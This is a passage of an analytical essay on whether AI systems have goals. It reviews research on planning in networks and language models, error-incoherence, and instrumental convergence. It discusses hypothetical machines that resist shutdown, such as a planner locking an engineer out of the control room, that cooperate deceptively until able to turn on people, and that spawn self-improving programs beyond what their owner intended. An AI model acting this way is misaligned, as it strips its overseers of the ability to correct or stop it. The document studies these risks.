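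The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks and, with a few exceptions, in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. That is plausible for block-stacking, but they say that establishing it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The models tested are now old, and an attempt to include reasoning models failed because they often invented the environment's replies.

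Of the four views, the disturbance view is closest to this measure, since a model scores well by reaching a target despite noise and interruptions, by whatever means. But the score assumes that the system has been given a goal and reflects how fully the system pursues it. The press would score 1 for making paperclips because it constantly uses the one ability it has, so a high score can't show that a system has a goal. A low score is ambiguous too, because developers may have trained the model to finish promptly and keep its answers short, and measuring each block once might be a good way to do that.

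*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) combines tests of this kind with an examination of the agent's internals. The study first checked what the agent could do and then altered its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. The study also looked for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned, using probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The behavioural tests are based on the disturbance view. The probes draw partly on the comparison view, because they look for a goal inside the system, but finding information about a goal does not show that the system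 compares actions.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) casts doubt on both approaches. It identifies conceptual and technical problems with the MEG measure, argues that it is hard to define what counts as a goal inside a network, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. MEG scores do depend on which variables the observer chooses, which supports this conclusion up to a point. But two researchers who agree to measure goal-directedness toward cheese will get the same score for the mouse, 0.19.

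### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence that a trained network can resemble the planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a world model or a search procedure.

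They say a system plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This is the comparison view, except that the world model doesn't have to be a separate part.

Bush and colleagues first tested whether the network represents its own future moves. For each square of the board, the network keeps 32 numbers in its working memory. They trained probes to predict from those numbers whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network had computed something about the future that wasn't plain from the position. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

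A network might carry such information without using it, as Alexander's robot carried a side module that understood holograms. To test this, the researchers changed the information. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long route. They added the pattern that the probe had learned for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the direction leading into the long route to the numbers at the start of that route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random patterns of the same size.

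| Layer of the network | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each percentage is an average over 200 levels and five probes. Results for random patterns varied widely from pattern to pattern, but the intended patterns clearly worked better. The network's representation of its future moves therefore helps produce those moves.

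This shows that the network follows something like a plan, but a system could produce a single route by rule of thumb and follow it without comparing it with any other. Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples to support the claim that the network evaluates its plans. In some, the arrows first trace an obvious but blocked route, then change to a longer one that works. In others, the network reassigns boxes to different targets. The arrows seem to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

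Two further results fit this reading, since a lookup table would not benefit from extra time to compute. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the network's plans became more accurate as it kept computing. During training, the network began to benefit from extra computing time at about the stage when the researchers could first use probes to read its plans reliably.

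The intervention changed the plan but not the goal. Nobody found a stored goal that an engineer could replace, as one could in the planner. By the comparison view's standard, we have good evidence of planning but no direct evidence of a stored objective. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a second type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

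### Rhymes that a language model picks in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by Anthropic, can choose a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, even though it writes only one word, or piece of a word, at a time. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, which breaks its activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. In an example described in TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, the model selected "rabbit" and then composed the line that led up to it.

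Researchers suppressed the feature for the chosen word at the line break and injected the feature for another. The model then ended its line differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect, which suggests that the model selected its rhyme at the line break.

This too assumes the comparison view, or at least its requirement that a representation of an outcome guide the steps towards it. Several candidate words were active at once, which resembles the planner's list of options. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted the line each word would require and chose the word with the best line. The chosen word might just have had the strongest association with the previous line. Planning one line of verse also doesn't show whether the model has any aim that lasts beyond the poem.

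Later studies looked for the same thing in other models, with mixed results. *What's the Plan?* (2026) calls the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku qualitative and offers simpler tests that researchers can run on many models. It reports that steering a model's internal activity can change the rhyme the model produces or its answer to a question, and that the circuits involved parallel those in Haiku.

Ma and Rui are more cautious in *Where's the Plan?*. They examined three families of openly available models, at more than ten sizes in total. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line boundary, and more clearly in larger models. To test whether this information affected the rhyme, they copied activity from one run of a model into another run. The information at the line boundary affected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. In the others it was present but didn't drive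 the rhyme, so a probe alone would have been misleading.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if a representation of a later word helps cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes what they write. In rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

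This standard is useful because it excludes a model that represents a rhyme in advance but writes the rest of the line without regard to it. It is close to the standard that makes the planner's order for wire part of a plan, since the planner places the order because of the paperclips that will follow.

### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or incoherence

While these experiments cover what systems do when things go right, Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes. They asked whether actual models err in the same direction every time, as a paperclip maximizer does, or whether their errors are a "hot mess" with no consistent direction.

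They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose three machines are meant to produce 100 paperclips a minute. One always produces 90. Its squared bias is 100 and its variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another produces 80 half the time and 120 the other half. It averages 100, so its squared bias is zero and its error-incoherence is 1. The third produces 80 half the time and 100 the other half. It averages 90, and its squared bias and variance are both 100, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

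Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Each model generally attempted each task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

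Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. To check, the researchers divided the answers to each question into those with more and less reasoning than usual for that question. The answers with more reasoning were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model that happens to get confused on one attempt may both reason for longer and give an odd answer.

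Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become less consistent with size, though this trend was noisy.

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, much as the square-root program does. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

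Averaging several attempts reduces the scatter. If the machine with a squared bias and variance of 100 each averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall to 25 and its error-incoherence to 0.2. The variance of o4-mini fell in this way. But a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, so the researchers expect errors to build up over long tasks.

The measure relies on something like the disturbance view, with the randomness of each attempt as the disturbance. A system counts as coherent if it keeps getting the same result. By this standard, a press is coherent if a badly set cam makes it bend every paperclip in the same wrong way, and so is a model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Yet neither is pursuing a wrong goal, and a consistent error can come from a fixed routine or a false belief.

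The opposite mistake is also possible. A model whose goal is to fail a test with four options per question might pick one of the three wrong answers at random each time. If we score the right answer as 1 and the others as 0, the model's squared bias is 4/3 and its variance is 2/3, so a third of its error counts as incoherence even though its goal never changes.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that *The Hot Mess of AI* shifts from a technical meaning of "incoherence" to the everyday one. He also argues that the experiments don't justify the paper's conclusions about future AI, and wouldn't have justified them if the results had gone the other way. In a February 2026 blog post, Hägele and colleagues had summed up their finding by saying that incoherence, not systematic misalignment, increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder. The April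 version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", where the conference abstract uses "incoherence".

Two other LessWrong posts criticise the inference from the data. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, sorting questions by length of reasoning is not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. The second post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main observation as important but says that the single number combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

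RobertM's objection about the word seems right. The results show that these models' mistakes on long tasks vary considerably between attempts. That is evidence against picturing the models as relentless maximizers of some wrong answer, but the tasks gave them little opportunity to behave that way. Each task had a clear target, and the researchers believe that the training objectives matched it reasonably well. They warn that if developers train a very capable system on a badly specified objective, variance could shrink and the error in the objective could dominate. The popular story of the paperclip maximizer describes that case, which these experiments didn't test.

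## Whether the danger in the thought experiment depends on the answer

The paperclip maximizer is frightening because of what it would do to make more paperclips, such as seizing steel or keeping engineers away from the off switch, even though nobody gave it those goals. They are instrumental goals, which a machine pursues because they help it reach another goal. A final goal is one that a machine pursues for its own sake.

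In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly all advanced AI systems would share certain instrumental goals, which he called "basic drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates were survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

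### Wire, power and a locked door

Suppose the planner's utility function counts the paperclips the factory makes over the next 100 days, and the line makes 1,000 a day when nothing goes wrong. Each row of the table describes one problem on its own.

| Problem | Remedy | Paperclips without the remedy | Paperclips with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wire will run out after 50 days | Order more, which costs half a day of production | 50,000 | 99,500 |
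| The power will fail on 10 of the days | Install a generator, which costs two days | 90,000 | 98,000 |
| An engineer will switch everything off after 10 days | Lock the control room, which costs one day | 10,000 | 99,000 |

The planner chooses the remedy in every row because the prediction is higher. It doesn't have to fear the off switch or value its own existence. If a copy on another computer would run the factory equally well, letting the engineer switch off the original would not lower the prediction. Bostrom therefore thinks that for software, keeping the same final goal may matter more than the survival of any particular machine.

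These choices depend on several assumptions, including that the planner's goal extends into the future. If it counted only today's paperclips, it would lose the whole day's output by locking the control room and gain nothing, so it would leave the door open.

It also needs a wide enough range of actions. A planner that can only choose among three line speeds may correctly predict the wire shortage and still do nothing about it.

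The planner's world model must be good enough to include the engineer and the switch. Otherwise, the planner predicts 100,000 paperclips if it carries on as usual and 99,000 if it spends a day on the lock, so it carries on and the engineer switches it off on schedule.

Finally, the goal has to be open-ended, so that more paperclips are always better. A planner that needed only 10,000 would have them by the tenth evening and could let the engineer in. But limiting the number may not remove the danger. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications.

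Suppose the batch has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and each inspection finds and repairs nine faults in ten. The chance that a fault remains falls to 0.1% after one inspection and 0.01% after two, but it never reaches zero. If the agent has no penalty for inspecting, it will keep inspecting and acquiring the means to inspect. With a small penalty for using electricity, it would stop as soon as another inspection improved its chances by less than the penalty. So whether a goal is dangerous depends less on whether it has an upper limit than on whether the agent is penalized for the resources it uses to pursue it.

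In an ordinary factory, a planner with these instrumental goals would be a nuisance, but someone could cut its power. Bostrom's argument is about a superintelligence without serious rivals. Such a machine could build self-replicating spacecraft and, by launching one successful probe, gradually collect resources from much of the observable universe. He adds that agents without technology that makes expansion this easy may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and that competition between equally powerful agents complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

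The machine might also behave well for a long time, because it will cooperate with people while it expects that to produce more paperclips. Bostrom warns that it would turn on them as soon as it expected to make more by getting rid of them.

### Where the reasoning stops for the press and the regulator

Only the first step of the reasoning applies to the press. More wire would lead to more paperclips, but the press makes no predictions, so this fact can't affect what it does. It won't resist an engineer who reaches for the switch, because its twelve movements are the same whether she is there or not.

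The regulator gets slightly further, since it responds to the falling rate when the wire runs out, but it can only speed up the feed. An engineer could give it a button for ordering wire, but she would also have to write a rule for pressing the button, such as "order one coil when fewer than two are left". The regulator would then keep about two coils in stock and never stockpile a hundred. She would need more rules to make it install a generator or lock a door. The planner arrives at all these actions from the single instruction to count paperclips.

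A lookup table of the planner's responses would also order wire, install the generator and lock the control room. On the comparison view the table has no goal, but it still locks the engineer out. The danger to her therefore doesn't depend on whether the machine compares its options when it acts. Comparing options matters because it explains how a machine could do all this without anyone having written those actions down.

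### A press that copies itself

A machine can also be dangerous without behaving like the planner. Suppose an engineer extends the press's routine so that each day it collects steel and builds another press with the same program. After thirty days there will be 2³⁰ presses, or more than a billion. If each contains a tonne of steel, they will have used more than a billion tonnes without any press having predicted anything or chosen between actions.

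These presses would be easier to stop than a paperclip maximizer. If one press can't get over a certain kind of fence, none of them can, and they will keep running into it. A paperclip maximizer would look for a way around the fence or prevent people from building it. Having a goal makes a machine harder to stop, but a machine without one may still do its damage before anyone can stop it if it spreads fast enough.

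The self-copying press would need a remarkably capable designer, because its fixed movements would have to work everywhere its copies ended up. Part of the problem therefore moves from the press to whoever or whatever designs it.

### A system that only answers questions

In a story by the LessWrong user Veedrac, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the designer is a language model that only answers questions. Its owner has good reasons to think it is safe. It has no wants and no memory between questions, and can't do more than about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. It is also better than any person at coming up with answers.

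The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The model writes this program because repeatedly consulting a capable model would be an effective way to get paperclips, not because it has developed a secret wish to act in the world.

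The owner doesn't run the program, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened if he had. The program might have crashed, or placed a large number of orders. Or one of the model's answers might have included code to fix the poor coordination between the attempts. Further answers could then have improved that code until, without the model becoming any smarter, a growing network of programs was pursuing paperclips by every means the model could suggest.

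Forbidding the model to recommend itself doesn't help, because it then recommends another model. If the owner asks only for advice on running a factory, it may help him invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which he would control but which would kill everyone if given the wrong instructions. Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in "optimality", by which he means being extremely good at finding what works. Very effective answers to ordinary questions can be very dangerous, and agents are dangerous because they act on them.

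The jump from a short program to a self-improving network is the most speculative part of the story, but the story's main point doesn't depend on it. Suppose we disconnect the planner from the factory, so that it only prints its best plan, and hire a clerk to carry out whatever it prints. If the plan includes locking the control room, the clerk will lock it. Together they do what the planner used to do alone, even though the planner now only solves problems and the clerk has no interest in paperclips.

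But the clerk can refuse, which is an advantage. Veedrac grants that abstaining is easier without an agent, and that the network in the story could count as an agent. So the story shows that the cleverest part of a dangerous system need not have a goal. It is weaker evidence that the whole system can lack one, because the network keeps working towards paperclips when parts of it fail, which is what the disturbance view requires. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objected that it treats agency and optimization power as independent, and called this clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two.

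### Whether a rule-follower would turn into a maximizer

If machines without goals tended to acquire them, it would matter less whether the first ones we built had goals. In her AI Impacts post replying to Shah, Katja Grace argues that such a tendency exists, at least for machines that already have weak or conflicting goals.

Shah pointed out that an observer can always invent a utility function that a machine's behaviour maximizes. Grace replies that this doesn't make the machine's own preferences consistent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, and the extra dollar buys him only morning classes that he can't attend. If the program made these choices because it wanted to save money and get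 a better membership, but weighted these aims differently each time, it has wasted money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to change. The program might notice the conflict and revise its preferences, its makers might revise them, or more consistent programs might outcompete it. She expects the revised program to resemble the old one but to push harder in some direction, because it would waste less effort on preferences that work against each other.

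She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and a machine with nothing like preferences may be under no such pressure from within.

Shah accepted most of this in the comments on the AI Impacts post, agreeing that a system with weak goals has some reason to develop stronger ones. He had disputed an earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, which he said doesn't follow from principles of rationality. He thought a superintelligence would probably care about something, but that this depended on how people built it. He thought a superintelligent expert system might not, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a language model of the time, cared about anything.

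Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone knew what it means for a real system to maximize expected utility. He compared utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. This is a serious problem for a trained network in which nobody has found a utility function, but less of one for the planner, because we can find the function in its program.

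The press has no preferences to reconcile, so it won't turn itself into a planner. Grace's other two routes still apply to the factory, because maximizers can replace rule-followers that never change themselves. An owner who wants more paperclips has a reason to replace the press with a planner, and if he keeps the press, a competitor with a planner may drive him out of business.

The LessWrong post *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* makes a similar prediction about language models. It argues that training a model to predict text doesn't encourage it to seek power, because the model learns to imitate rather than to bring about outcomes, but that reinforcement learning on long tasks does, because it rewards the model for results. The post also argues that leading developers would find it hard to stop others from building such systems.

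*Discovering language model behaviors* provides some early evidence about what language models say on the subject. It used 154 sets of test questions written by language models, and larger models' answers expressed more desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. But a model trained on human writing may give such answers because people have written stories in which machines say these things. Expressing a desire for resources is also different from choosing a plan because it leads to resources. Even if a model did choose such a plan after a prompt told it to make paperclips, this would show that it can work out instrumental goals, not that it had a final goal before the prompt.

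### Whether a clever machine would question its goal

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to see that covering it with paperclips is wrong. They reconstruct the argument for danger as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals.

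In "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?" (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the premises of the standard argument for existential risk from AI use "intelligence" in different senses. A machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They argue that a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goal and give it up.

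Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear such machines imagine it realising that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but they never imagine it realising that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking should stop there, and call this limit arbitrary.

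In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could think about its goal but would need some standard for deciding whether to change it, and that it would still have its old goal while deciding. A paperclip maximizer that considers protecting ecosystems instead will therefore compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will usually keep its current goal, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

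The Go machine can likewise consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it will conclude that killing everyone isn't bad in itself. If "bad" means "increases suffering", it may well agree that it is, but its program selects actions by how many games they win. So the machine can judge very well what people call wrong without this affecting what it does, just as the intelligent side module in Alexander's robot had no effect on the laser.

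This reply relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He leaves open whether a strange goal might be irrational in some richer sense, because he wants to know what such a machine would do. The planner is a simple example, since it became no better or worse at predicting and planning when the engineer replaced "paperclips" with "staples".

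Häggström admits that his defence has a gap, because there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and be compelled to act on. He doubts that all of this is true, but if it is, a superintelligence couldn't keep just any goal, and he concedes that his reply then assumes what it has to prove. Even this wouldn't guarantee our safety. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

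Other philosophers question whether a rational agent must try to keep its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because the old goal is no longer its own. This may be right about what rationality requires in general. But the planner will reject any plan to rewrite its own utility function that it predicts will lead to fewer paperclips, whether or not rationality forbids the change.

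A paperclip maximizer will accept a new goal if doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find, unless the maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer adopts the new goal and is no longer a paperclip maximizer.

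### How far instrumental goals follow from an unknown goal

We could infer the planner's wire and locked door from its goal, which we already knew. The instrumental convergence thesis goes further and makes predictions about machines whose goals we don't know, such as the squiggle maximizer before anyone has looked inside it.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. A superintelligence whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by first improving its mind or hoarding resources, because that would delay the milk.

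To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. If it faces a single choice between two actions with different consequences, it is just as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even if one action is to acquire resources, since it might dislike what it has to do to get them.

Gallow does find three biases. The machine is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results gets an average score, which is usually middling, while an action with one certain result can score very high or very low, so it is more often the best. In one illustration with three options, the one that leaves least to chance has about a 38% chance of being chosen, compared with about 33% and 29% for the others. The machine is also biased towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom thought, and towards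 actions that give it more choices later.

He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly. He also doubts that we should treat a machine's desires as random, since a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of results, or of probabilities of results. An agent with a random goal is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. Survival nearly always meets this condition, because a surviving agent can either act or remain inactive, while a destroyed agent can't act.

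But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no answer to which position gives more power. Suppose there are four possible results. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one result to a half, leaving each of the others at one in six.

| | Rule out one result | Raise the chance of one result |
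|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result if three of the four are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Chance of a good result if only one is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please will choose the first position, and one that is hard to please will choose the second, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goal. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of positions by power has this problem.

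Others question the foundations of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, for example whether raising the chance of reaching the goal is enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to state the argument mathematically, and other researchers have since proved several theorems about seeking power. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes that such theorems support the fears about AI. Tarsney adds that the theorems rely on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals or its surroundings.

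Tarsney's own result matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With almost any goal, such an agent would do better to take the chance, unless it expected to do very well without that power or to lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI with an unknown goal will do in a world where many powerful agents keep one another in check.
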